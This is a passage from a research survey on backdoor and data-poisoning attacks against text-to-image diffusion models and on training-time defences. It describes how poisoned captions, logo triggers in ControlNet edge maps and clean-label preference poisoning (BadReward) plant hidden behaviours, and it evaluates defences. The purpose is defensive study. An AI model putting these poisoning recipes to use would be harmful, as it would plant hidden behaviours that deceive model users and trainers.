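In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) first tested the effect of wrong labels and captions. They trained more than 50 models, some on ImageNet with class labels and some on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They corrupted between 2.5% and 20% of the pairs in each dataset, by changing a label to a random one or by swapping the captions of two images. Corrupting up to about 7.5% of the pairs made the generated images better and more varied. With more corruption, most measures got worse, though some stayed better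 than the clean model's. The pattern held when GPT-4 rewrote the captions to introduce errors.

They then turned the finding into a training method, which adds fresh noise to every embedding at every step. In the uniform version, each number in $\delta$ lies between $-\gamma/\sqrt{d}$ and $\gamma/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the embedding and $\gamma$ sets the strength. A second version uses Gaussian noise. With $\gamma = 1$ they obtained these FIDs:

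| Model | Training data | No noise | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | ImageNet | 9.44 | 7.00 | 6.91 |
| Diffusion transformer | ImageNet | 6.76 | 5.51 | 5.92 |
| Latent diffusion | CC3M | 19.85 | 17.93 | 18.59 |
| Latent consistency model | CC3M | 23.59 | 22.91 | 23.40 |

Adding noise to the latent code instead changed the FID by less than 0.4 in every case. The benefit of embedding noise also carried over to later fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues adapted the CC3M-trained latent diffusion model to follow edge drawings, Gaussian embedding noise in pre-training lowered the FID from 40.65 to 34.57. So trainers can try embedding noise of this strength as a backdoor defense without losing image quality.

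Their theory replaces pictures with a simple mixture in which each class $k$ is a Gaussian cloud around a mean. The denoiser is linear and has a separate set of weights for each class. It receives the class as a vector with a single 1 in it, plus noise $\gamma\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian. Because the noise averages to zero, it enters the expected loss only through its square, as a penalty on the weights that read the label. If the best output without noise is $b$, the label's contribution $v$ minimises $\lVert v-b\rVert^2 + \gamma^2\lVert v\rVert^2$, which gives $v = b/(1+\gamma^2)$. Following this through the whole generation process, Chen and colleagues prove that the samples for class $k$ follow

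$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_k}{1+\gamma^2},\ \ \Sigma_k + \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\lVert\hat\mu_k\rVert^2\, I\right)$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of that class in the training data. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the mean keeps 80% of its size, and the variance in every direction grows by a fifth of $\lVert\hat\mu_k\rVert^2$.

Under the lemma, noise shrinks every class by the same factor, however many examples the class has. If the attacker's target were one of these classes, it would shrink only as much as the class for dogs. Each class also has its own weights, so the noise never causes the network to treat one label as another. A defence would need this to happen, because it would pull a triggered caption back towards its clean neighbours.

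The 80% figure applies only to the theory. The lemma uses $\gamma$ directly, while the training method divides it by $\sqrt{d}$. Chen and colleagues give the noise strength in their experiments as about 0.04, and at that strength 99.8% of the mean remains under the lemma. Their proof that noise improves quality also requires $\gamma$ to be at most roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of images in the largest class. For 1,300 images, that limit is about 0.03.

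These papers are about quality and diversity, and their experiments include no attacker or trigger. The wrong labels and swapped captions are random, so no word is consistently paired with the same wrong image.

A separate calculation shows how strong the noise would have to be. Suppose $n$ clean pairs have the embedding $c$, and $m$ poisoned pairs have the embedding $c'$, a distance $D$ away because of the trigger. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in the embedding. While the latent is still almost pure static, the share of the ideal prediction at $c'$ that comes from poisoned pairs is

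$$\pi = \frac{m}{m + n\,e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

With ten clean pairs for each poisoned one, this share is about 42% when $D = 2\sigma$ and 99.7% when $D = 4\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.04$, a trigger that moves the embedding by 0.16 therefore keeps almost its full effect. Stronger noise would blur more triggers, but, like the sensitivity penalty, it would also blur the name of a rare dog breed whose embedding lies close to that of "dog".

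### Several captions for one picture

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that captions strongly influence this copying. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on ImageNette with four kinds of caption: the same sentence for every picture, the class name, a description generated by BLIP, or six random tokens. Copying was lowest with the shared sentence and highest with the BLIP descriptions. They concluded that very specific captions act like keys that retrieve particular training images. Their remedies may also be relevant to backdoors, because a rare trigger is a specific piece of text that retrieves a specific output.

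To compare remedies, they fine-tuned models on 10,000 captioned web images and generated 4,000 pictures from each model. They used SSCD to score each picture's similarity to its closest training image, and they report the 95th percentile of these scores, which reflects the worst copying. A score above 0.5 usually means that part of the picture is a copy.

| Change to the caption | Applied in training | Applied at generation |
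|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| Random choice among 20 BLIP captions and the original | 0.420 | not applicable |
| Gaussian noise in the embedding | 0.560 | 0.615 |
| Some captions replaced entirely by random words | 0.565 | not tested |
| Single words replaced or added at random | 0.638 | 0.524 |
| A word from the caption repeated | 0.614 | 0.576 |
| A random number added | not tested | 0.556 |

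Randomly changing words in captions during training did not reduce copying, but doing the same to prompts at generation reduced it more than any other method tested. When the training set contained duplicated images, the caption changes increased copying, raising the score from 0.576 to 0.645. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a changed prompt no longer matches the caption the model learned, whereas changed captions in training teach the model to link more captions to the same image. The training result is discouraging for attempts to remove a backdoor trigger by randomly changing caption words.

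Multiple captions did much better, and they would also make the model train on an attacker's caption less often. With 20 BLIP captions and the original, the attacker's wording comes up about once in 21 times. The other 20 times, a cat picture that the attacker labelled as a dog gets a caption about a cat. This is a milder form of recaptioning with the same drawback, because a painter's name in the original caption would also appear only about once in 21 times.

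A follow-up, *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), used less specific captions. The replication score fell from 0.662 to 0.449, while the FID barely changed (17.39 to 17.41). A second technique, which mixes other material into the latent code and the caption embedding, lowered the score to 0.416 and slightly improved the FID. Much stronger mixing lowered the score to 0.257 but raised the FID to 61.95. Less specific captions would probably omit unusual wording, which might include a trigger.

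Reducing copying may not weaken a backdoor, because these scores measure the link between one caption and one picture. A backdoor that turns dogs into cats relies on an association between the trigger, which hundreds of captions share, and a cat, which appears in hundreds of different pictures. The model can learn this association without memorising any of the pictures. SilentBadDiffusion does aim to reproduce one particular image, but that image never appears whole in the training data, so there is no single caption to vary.

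### How easily a changed prompt breaks a trigger

The other argument for condition perturbation is that many triggers stop working when the prompt changes. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* with a program that edits each prompt before it reaches the text encoder. The program maps look-alike foreign characters to Latin ones, replaces words with synonyms or translations, and then deletes, swaps or inserts a few letters.

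The method was tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4 against three attacks. Rickrolling, by Struppek and colleagues, attacks the text encoder. VillanDiffusion fine-tunes the denoising network with a modified loss. The third attack misuses Textual Inversion, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, by pairing the words "beautiful car" with pictures of a chow chow dog. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero for Rickrolling and Textual Inversion. For VillanDiffusion's two triggers, it fell from 99% to 28% and from 100% to 30%. The FID improved in every case, for instance from 41.36 to 31.25, although the test captions all described faces.

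Chew and colleagues explain the result by noting that Textual Inversion moves the embedding of "beautiful car" close to that of "chow chow" but leaves "beautiful automobile" where it was, so using a synonym avoids the backdoor. However, their next paper, *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), found that some backdoors spread to neighbouring words. After an EvilEdit attack on "beautiful cat", the prompt "pretty neko" still produced the attacker's zebra. With another EvilEdit trigger, "mb pen", replacing as many words as possible with synonyms left the attack's success rate at 100%. The 2024 program cut it to 63% but raised the FID from 12 to 85, probably because letter edits change meanings, as when "cat" becomes "car".

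PEPPER therefore uses GPT-4.1 to write a description that is distant in meaning but would look the same in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte", and to lengthen the prompt with harmless details. The table gives success rates as judged by CLIP, first for short prompts such as "a photo of" the trigger, then for longer captions.

| Attack and trigger | Short, undefended | Short, PEPPER | Long, undefended | Long, PEPPER | FID on long prompts, undefended and PEPPER |
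|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, U+0B20 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 23.4, 31.8 |
| Rickrolling, U+0585 | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 23.4, 31.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 27.2, 35.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% | 28.7, 36.4 |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 100% | 10% | 50% | 17% | 32.4, 42.9 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 22.7, 32.1 |
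| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 100% | 1% | 21% | 0% | 22.9, 32.4 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% | 23.7, 32.1 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 24.0, 32.5 |

PEPPER works well against attacks on the text encoder but fails against the trigger "latte coffee". EvilEdit had already failed on long prompts without PEPPER, so those results don't show that the defence works. PEPPER also raises FID by 8 to 10 points on long prompts. Chew and colleagues call this increase slight and attribute it to small changes of style, but it is far larger than the change in FID that the backdoor caused in BadT2I's own tests.

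One proposed explanation for why long prompts weaken triggers is that the attention weights over a prompt's tokens add up to 1, so more tokens leave less attention for the trigger. This assumes that tokens receive roughly equal attention, which a backdoor can change. The trigger "latte coffee" worked every time in long prompts. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes an attack whose trigger consistently replaces one object with another in varied and complex prompts. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) uses a sentence structure as its trigger, so changing single words may not remove it. Long prompts and word edits therefore probably work best against attacks that weren't designed to withstand them.

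These defences all change the prompt and leave the backdoor in the weights. They support perturbation during training only indirectly, by showing that many backdoors are activated by only a narrow range of text. The tested models had learned their triggers from unperturbed captions, and training on perturbed ones could widen that range.

### When the trigger drops out of the caption

In a dataset of one million image-caption pairs, an attacker might poison 1% by giving pictures of cats captions that combine a rare trigger word with a description of a dog. If the training code deletes each caption word with a probability of 30%, about 7,000 of the 10,000 poisoned pairs (0.7% of the dataset) still pair the trigger with a cat in each pass through the data. The other 3,000 (0.3%) pair a cat with an ordinary caption about a dog.

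The 7,000 pairs are still the only ones with the trigger, and they all match it with the target, so the ideal network learns the rule in full. Deletion only reduces how often the model trains on the trigger. Training about 1.4 times as long or adding 43% more poisoned pairs makes up the difference. Deletion could matter if the attacker has barely enough poisoned pairs or the training run is short, but it also removes 30% of the training examples for every rare legitimate word.

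The effect of the 3,000 pairs depends on how many clean pictures of dogs there are. Cats make up 3% of the pictures with ordinary dog captions if there are 97,000 clean ones, but 30% if there are only 7,000. In the second case, the defence has turned part of a triggered backdoor into concept poisoning of the word "dog". The leak may help an auditor, who can find cats among the dogs without knowing the trigger. If the attacker spread one target, such as a patch, over captions on every subject, the leak would put the patch on about 0.3% of ordinary pictures, which is easy to overlook.

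Unlike deletion, random word replacement sometimes puts the trigger into a clean caption. Zhai and colleagues found that clean images with the trigger in their captions quickly erased BadT2I's patch. Suppose captions have ten words, and the code replaces 30% of the words with random choices from a list of 50,000 that includes the trigger. In each pass over one million pairs, replacement would put each word on the list into clean captions about 60 times. That would have almost no effect against 7,000 poisoned captions. But if there were only 200 poisoned pairs, 140 would keep the trigger, and the poisoned share of captions containing it would drop from 100% to 70%.

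The effect grows with the dataset. In one billion pairs, the same procedure would put each word into about 60,000 clean captions per pass, far outnumbering the 200 poisoned pairs. It would also far outnumber the genuine captions for a painter whose name appears 200 times. A zero-width space is unlikely to be on a word list, and random replacement would almost never produce a phrase such as "I love diffusion".

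### Whether perturbation makes triggers more tolerant

If a trigger has several words, deletion mostly produces partial triggers. When each of three words has a 30% chance of being deleted, all three survive in 34% of cases and none in about 3%. In the remaining 63%, the model trains on the target paired with only one or two of the words. Zhai and colleagues found that poisoning with "I love diffusion", even without perturbation, produced a backdoor that also responded to some of the words. Training on partial triggers would presumably strengthen that response.

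Using synonyms and misspellings in training captions could also teach the model to respond to variants of a backdoor's trigger. A model that has seen the target with "beautiful car", "beautful car" and "pretty car" has learned to treat these phrases alike, which is what the trainer wants for ordinary words. The results on copying are consistent with this, since random word changes in training didn't make copying rarer. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) also found that more varied poisoned text made an attack on CLIP's training more successful, although CLIP isn't an image generator and the attacker supplied the variety.

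If this happens in diffusion models, perturbing captions during training would undermine the protection from perturbing prompts later. The 2024 program by Chew and colleagues works because "beautiful car" does not activate the backdoor. Training on poisoned captions with the same misspellings would remove that advantage. But a backdoor that responds to more wordings is more likely to be activated by accident, and someone may then notice it.

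No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often a trigger works after a text-to-image model is trained on poisoned data with perturbed captions or embeddings. Research on defences has concentrated on models that are already trained. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) compares its defence with four earlier ones against attacks including BadT2I, EvilEdit and Rickrolling, and mainly measures how accurately each detects triggered prompts. A test of perturbed training would need to include the exact trigger, close variants of it, and ordinary prompts, because a model could respond less often to the exact trigger and still produce the target for more prompts overall.

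## Experiments on fine-tuning with deliberately poisoned data

Fine-tuning is the most practical setting for testing whether a change in training prevents a backdoor. The datasets are small enough to poison by an exact amount, and the trainer controls the loss. An experimenter can train the same model with and without a defence on a few graphics cards, which would be impractical for a model trained on billions of pairs. The trainer usually trusts the starting model, so its response to any caption can serve as a baseline from before the poisoning.

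Small datasets also help attackers. Ten poisoned images make up 1% of a 1,000-image dataset, but an attacker would need ten million to reach 1% of a billion image-text pairs.

### Learning a new word from perturbed pictures

Textual Inversion is about the smallest kind of fine-tuning. Given a few pictures of a blue elephant, for example, training adjusts only the embedding of one new word until the frozen model draws that elephant when the word appears in a prompt. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) examines how protective perturbations spoil this process. It proposes a defence called Safe-Zone Training, which has three parts, each based on a finding about what the perturbations do.

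The first diagnosis is that the perturbations work at the same timesteps at which the new embedding mainly learns. Timesteps in Stable Diffusion run from 0 to 1,000. Near 0, the latent contains almost no noise, so the network does best by predicting almost none, whatever the caption. The loss is highest there, but the embedding has no influence on it. Near 1,000, the latent is almost pure noise, so the network can return its input and the loss is close to zero. The embedding therefore learns mainly at low and middle timesteps, up to about 600. The perturbations work there too because they are usually made by changing pixels to raise the average denoising loss, and the gradients used to do this are concentrated at those timesteps. Styborski and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed pictures at 21 timesteps, and found that the perturbation raised it at low and middle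 timesteps but not at either end. Their remedy is to train only at timesteps above a threshold.

The second diagnosis is that the perturbation spreads over the whole picture, because the recipe limits how much any one pixel may change but not how many pixels change. On clean pictures, Textual Inversion reduces the loss on the object and largely ignores the background, but on perturbed pictures it reduces the loss on both by the same proportion, so the new word also encodes the background. Safe-Zone Training therefore uses a segmentation model to outline the object and counts the loss only inside that outline.

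The third part is heavy JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 25. The perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, which JPEG discards. Before compression, the pixel changes cluster at the two extremes the recipe allows, but afterwards they follow a bell curve around zero, like ordinary compression error.

Put together, training adjusts the new word's embedding $v$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert M \odot (\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_v)-\epsilon)\rVert_2^2\,\right], \qquad t \sim U(t_{\min},T)$$

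where $z_t$ comes from the compressed picture, $c_v$ is the embedding of a caption that contains the new word, and the mask $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

Styborski and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.5 against six kinds of perturbation. ADM+ and SDS+ raise the denoising loss, ADM− and SDS− lower it, EA makes the image encoder confuse the picture with an unrelated one, and DA attacks the diffusion process. For each new word, they generated 120 pictures and compared them with the clean originals, using the features of DINOv2, an image-recognition network. These are the similarities on CustomConcept101, a public collection for testing this kind of personalisation:

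| Defence | Clean pictures | ADM+ | ADM− | EA | Average over six poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| PDMPure | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| JPEG | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Timesteps from 600 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Loss mask | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| JPEG and timesteps from 600 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
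| JPEG and loss mask | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

PDMPure, an earlier defence, redraws each picture with a diffusion model to remove the perturbation, but loses much of the subject. Safe-Zone Training does far better. Its average score on poisoned pictures equals that of ordinary training on clean ones, and it scores slightly higher when its own training pictures are clean.

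Most of the gain comes from JPEG and the mask. On its own, restricting the timesteps raises the average by only 0.01 and makes three of the six poisons (ADM−, SDS− and DA) more damaging. Adding it to JPEG and the mask contributes another 0.01. It is more useful when no masks are available, since JPEG with high timesteps reaches 0.43 and needs no second network.

The choice of timestep threshold matters a good deal. On ten objects that the researchers photographed or collected themselves, with five pictures each, ADM+ cut the similarity to 0.10. Training from timestep 600 raised it to 0.21, and training from 700 raised it to 0.28. The full method uses 500, along with a mask that extends 16 pixels beyond the object, because with a tight mask the object crowds out everything else in the prompt. Masking the loss also worked better than blanking out the background in the picture or the latent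 code for every poison except EA, probably because the network needs the background as context for the object.

These poisons disrupt learning but don't plant a backdoor. The similarity score measures how well the model learned from the pictures, and a backdoor attacker wants the model to learn from them well. Chew and colleagues tested a Textual Inversion attack whose chow chow photographs need no perturbation, so Safe-Zone Training would compress them, outline the dog and teach the model to draw it.

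Restricting the timesteps might even favour a backdoor. Heavy noise hides the fine detail of a perturbation, but the difference between a dog and a cat remains visible at much higher noise levels. The network also depends most on the caption at high timesteps, so training only on those would concentrate on the steps where a trigger word has the most influence. This may explain why Khrapov and colleagues, whose corrupted data consisted of whole stray pictures, regarded the noisiest steps as the vulnerable ones. The mask is more promising if the target is a patch in the corner, as in one version of BadT2I, because the loss would exclude the patch, but it wouldn't help if the target is the object itself.

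### A logo in the edge map

ControlNet is an add-on network that lets a user steer Stable Diffusion with an additional image, such as an edge map. Training changes only the add-on, while the diffusion model, called the backbone, stays frozen. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) planted a triggered backdoor in a ControlNet by poisoning its training data, without changing the training loss.

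To make a poisoned pair, they put their company's logo in the bottom-right corner of an ordinary photograph, covering a tenth of the photograph, and computed the edge map. They then paired that map with a sexually explicit picture instead of the photograph. The trigger is therefore in the control picture, here the edge map, and the prompt can be anything. Each training set had 1,000 pictures, so a poisoning rate of 1% meant ten poisoned pairs. They counted an attack as successful if a classifier labeled the generated picture explicit and its CLIP similarity to the attacker's picture was high enough.

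| Backbone and pictures | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, ImageNet | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| Stable Diffusion v2, ImageNet | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, celebrity faces | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion v2, celebrity faces | 98% | 74% | 92% |

A revised version of the paper gives the success rate at 1% as 90–98%, which matches three of these four settings but not the fourth, where it was 64%.

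In the last row, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 74% despite five times as much poison. With 100 test pictures, chance in the testing would explain a gap of only about ten points, so the training runs themselves must have turned out differently. Part of the reason may be that Lapid and Dubin stopped a run early if the backdoor worked on all of 50 validation pictures, which a victim who doesn't know the trigger could not do. A researcher who trains only one model with a defence and one without could wrongly credit the defence with a 24-point difference, so several runs of each would be necessary.

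The experiment also shows that freezing most of a model protects only the frozen part, and an attacker can still plant a backdoor in the part being trained. The backbone was frozen throughout, and the backdoor formed in the add-on. In a more extreme case, Chew and colleagues' chow chow attack trained only the embedding and still succeeded every time on short prompts.

This attack has a simple weakness that the paper does not test. A program computes each edge map from its picture, so a trainer can discard the supplied maps and compute new ones. The explicit picture would then get a map of its own edges, without the logo, which would remove the link between logo and target. This is equivalent to recaptioning, but without its main drawback, the loss of painters' names. Lapid and Dubin recommend checking where control maps come from and cleaning them. A trainer who downloads a finished ControlNet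 can't do this, and they consider that case the most likely. They counted more than 1,100 versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Their revised paper adds a defence called clean fine-tuning, which trains the poisoned ControlNet further on sanitised data, at a lower learning rate and with the backbone still frozen. This repairs a poisoned model rather than preventing the backdoor, a distinction that *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) also makes for classifiers. It also requires clean data, and a trainer who had enough clean data at the start could have used it instead of the poisoned set.

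Fine-tuning on clean data may have only a limited effect on the backdoor. Clean edge maps don't contain the logo, so nothing in the new data contradicts the learned link between the logo and explicit pictures. This is probably also why the patch that Zhai and colleagues planted survived 10,000 further steps on clean data. A lower learning rate protects the ControlNet's ordinary skills by changing the weights less, but presumably this protects the backdoor too.

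### Poisoned preferences

Many developers now follow ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they show people two pictures for the same prompt and train the model towards the ones people prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* surveyed 14 well-known image models and found that all five with a public technical report since August 2025 had used RLHF.

RLHF with a clean reward can weaken an existing backdoor. Duan, Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump when a prompt mentioned a joker. They then ran RLHF with a clean reward on many joker prompts, and the attack gradually faded. These prompts included the trigger, as did the clean captions that Zhai and colleagues used to erase their patch. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to hope that it appears often enough in the RLHF prompts.

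The BadReward attack poisons preference data. The attacker chooses an ordinary word as the trigger and something the prompt doesn't mention as the target, such as "fruit" and strawberries, or "CEO" and baldness. For a prompt about fruit, the attacker makes a good picture without strawberries and slightly changes its pixels until a standard image encoder such as CLIP gives it almost the same features as a picture of strawberries. The attacker submits this picture together with a worse one. Annotators choose the better-looking picture, so the reward model learns to favor the features of strawberries. This is a clean-label attack because the labels reflect the annotators' real preferences.

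The choices can train a reward model, which then scores the image model's output during reinforcement learning with an algorithm called GRPO, or they can train the image model directly with an algorithm called DPO. The researchers poisoned 2% of a dataset of about 45,000 pairs and tried six combinations of trigger and target on two image models with both algorithms. In 22 of the 24 cases, the target appeared in 41–97% of pictures for triggered prompts, compared with 0–27% before the attack. On other prompts, scores on two standard measures of prompt fit and visual appeal changed by less than 1%. Both failures involved anime-style cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5. That model had produced none in 256 pictures before the attack, so the poisoned reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

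BadReward's triggers are everyday words that also occur in clean data, so the attack is closer to concept poisoning than to a backdoor with a secret phrase.

### Why two audits missed the poisoned pairs

Re-annotating the data would have kept nearly all the poisoned labels. In a blind study, new annotators judged 120 poisoned pairs, with three annotators for each pair, and the majority chose the attacker's picture in 110 (91.67%). When asked to look for anything odd, they flagged one picture of the 120. The poisoned labels were mostly correct by the annotators' usual standard, since the attacker's pictures were better. *The Alignment Illusion* calls the study limited evidence because it was small.

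Statistical checks did little better. The researchers tried six detectors, each of which gave every pair an anomaly score. The most successful used the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(g)=\sqrt{(g-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(g-\mu)}$$

where $g$ is the encoder's feature vector for the chosen picture, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of such vectors in clean data. It measures how far a picture lies from the centre of the clean ones, allowing for the directions in which clean pictures vary a lot anyway. An Isolation Forest instead counts how few random cuts separate a picture from the rest. The last two detectors in the table use a reward model trained on clean data, which should give a low score to a picture with the features of strawberries when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

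| What the detector examines | AUROC | Poison found at 1% false positives | Poison found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen picture, Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Chosen picture, Isolation Forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the two pictures, Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two pictures, Isolation Forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
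| Reward of the chosen picture | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap in reward between the two pictures | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

An AUROC of 0.808 is compatible with finding only 6.4% of the poison at a false positive rate of 1%, because the two figures compare the poison with different clean pairs. A high AUROC only requires the poison to look stranger than a typical clean pair, but to be caught at that false positive rate, it has to look stranger than 99% of them. Web and generated pictures include many odd ones, and these fill the top of the ranking.

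If clean and poisoned scores both followed normal distributions of the same width, an AUROC of 0.808 would put their means about 1.23 standard deviations apart. The threshold that flags 1% of clean samples would lie 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean, so it would catch about 14% of poisoned samples. The actual rate is 6.4%, less than half of that, which suggests that poisoned scores cluster in the upper-middle of the clean range and seldom reach the extremes.

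Even the 0.808 may overstate how well the detector identifies poisoned pictures. The poisoned pictures all came from one generator, Flux.1, and the clean ones came from 18 others, so the detector may have relied partly on Flux.1's style. An attacker could remove that cue by using more generators.

At a false positive rate of 5%, the best detector would lower the poisoning rate from 2% to about 1.6%, and only about 9% of the pairs it discarded would be poisoned. In a separate test with the fruit trigger and attacker-controlled labels, the reward was most distorted at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, so filtering at this level would probably make little difference to the attack.

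### Would a hardened objective help?

The researchers did not test a hardened training objective. They argue against relying on one. Regularization, in their view, reduces the size of the poison's effect on the reward, but the reward model still learns which picture should win, and reinforcement learning then amplifies that ordering. The reward model's loss for a preferred picture $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$ is

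$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the reward for a picture given the prompt $p$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the gap into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the gap grows, so any feature that the poisoned winners share will earn some reward.

The argument is strong for GRPO, which generates a group of pictures for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 2. Because shrinking every reward by the same factor changes nothing, a useful regularizer would have to shrink the reward for strawberries more than the reward for good pictures.

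But the argument leaves out a defence that the training objective already contains. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(p,x)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid p)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid p)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their outputs diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each picture by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the reward is $\Delta r$ higher for pictures with strawberries than for those without, the odds of getting strawberries are multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$.

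On SDXL with GRPO, the share of pictures containing strawberries rose from 9.38% to 85.94%, a 59-fold increase in the odds. Under the formula, doubling $\beta$ would reduce that factor to its square root, about 7.7, so strawberries would appear in about 44% of pictures. This estimate is rough, since GRPO rescales the rewards and training may stop before it reaches the best solution. A doubled penalty would also limit the learning of every other preference just as much. Still, the experiment would be easy to run, and BadReward's high success rates show only that the penalty in use was too weak to stop the attack.

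### The missing experiment

None of the three studies trained a text-to-image model on triggered poison under an objective designed to resist it and then counted how often the trigger worked. Styborski and colleagues changed the training objective but used poison without a trigger, while the ControlNet and BadReward experiments used triggers but kept the usual objective. The results still help to judge which changes deserve such a test.

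Early stopping looks unpromising. Duan, Yao and colleagues also poisoned ordinary fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 3.5 as a comparison for BadReward. After 128 of 768 poisoned samples, the model already drew all six targets more often than the clean model did. In the ControlNet experiment, even at a poisoning rate of 1%, Stable Diffusion v1.5 was producing explicit pictures almost every time by the tenth of 100 epochs, when it had seen each of the ten poisoned pairs only about ten times. Stable Diffusion v2 took longer. Stopping early helps only if the model learns its proper task before the backdoor, and a trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the model has already learned the backdoor.

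**Clipping gradients and adding noise**, as in differentially private training, limits how far each example can move the weights and masks the remaining effect. With the ControlNet settings of 1,000 images, batches of eight and 100 epochs, training takes 12,500 steps and uses ten poisoned pairs 1,000 times in total. If every clipped gradient from these pairs has size $C$ and they all point the same way, they add up to $1{,}000\,C$. Noise of standard deviation $C$ at every step adds up to only about $112\,C$ in that direction, because random changes partly cancel. The noise would have to be about nine times stronger to match the poison, and it would then also mask any legitimate subject with ten images.

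*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) sets aside 1% of a classifier's training images as probable poison and later trains the classifier to unlearn them. Isolating suspicious examples would be harder with a diffusion model if the trainer ranks examples by loss. Styborski and colleagues found that the loss on any picture ranges from its maximum to nearly zero depending on the timestep, so a single loss value depends more on the timestep than on the picture. The trainer would have to measure every image-caption pair at the same timesteps before comparing them.

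**Limiting the rank of the update**, as LoRA does, restricts the trained matrices to a few independent directions. The frozen-backbone and single-embedding attacks make it doubtful that even a very low rank would prevent a model from learning a backdoor alongside the intended subject, because mapping one trigger to one target seems to need very little capacity.

**A penalty for drifting from the clean model** makes the best use of what fine-tuning offers. Suppose the trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and penalises any departure from it on every caption in the training set. For a poisoned caption, let $a$ be the clean model's noise prediction and $b$ the one that the poisoned picture teaches. Minimising $\lVert f-b\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f-a\rVert^2$ gives

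$$f=\frac{b+\lambda a}{1+\lambda}$$

The trainer doesn't need to know the trigger. A clean model will still draw a dog if a caption about a dog contains an invisible character, so $a$ pulls the prediction back towards a dog on the captions that the attacker poisoned. BadT2I includes a similar term but applies it only to clean captions, so the term hides the backdoor instead of suppressing it.

With $\lambda=1$, the penalty halves the shift towards the target. That may not be enough, because guidance multiplies the caption's effect during generation. At a typical scale of 7.5, the halved shift still has almost four times the effect that the full shift would have without guidance. The penalty also halves what the model learns about a new subject. This would be a serious problem for a trainer who wants to teach the model a blue elephant, but might hardly matter to one who only wants better lighting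 and composition. A useful experiment would therefore vary $\lambda$ and measure both the trigger's success and the intended learning, with enough runs to rule out chance as the cause of a 24-point difference.

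## Evidence from classifiers, image-text encoders and other generative models

The experiment missing for text-to-image models is common for image classifiers, and similar experiments exist for CLIP, image-only encoders and diffusion models that generate text. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that defences built to classify whole images don't automatically work for models that locate or outline objects. Generating images from captions differs even more from classification, so it matters which property of the model each defence exploits.

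### Unlearning a trigger in a classifier

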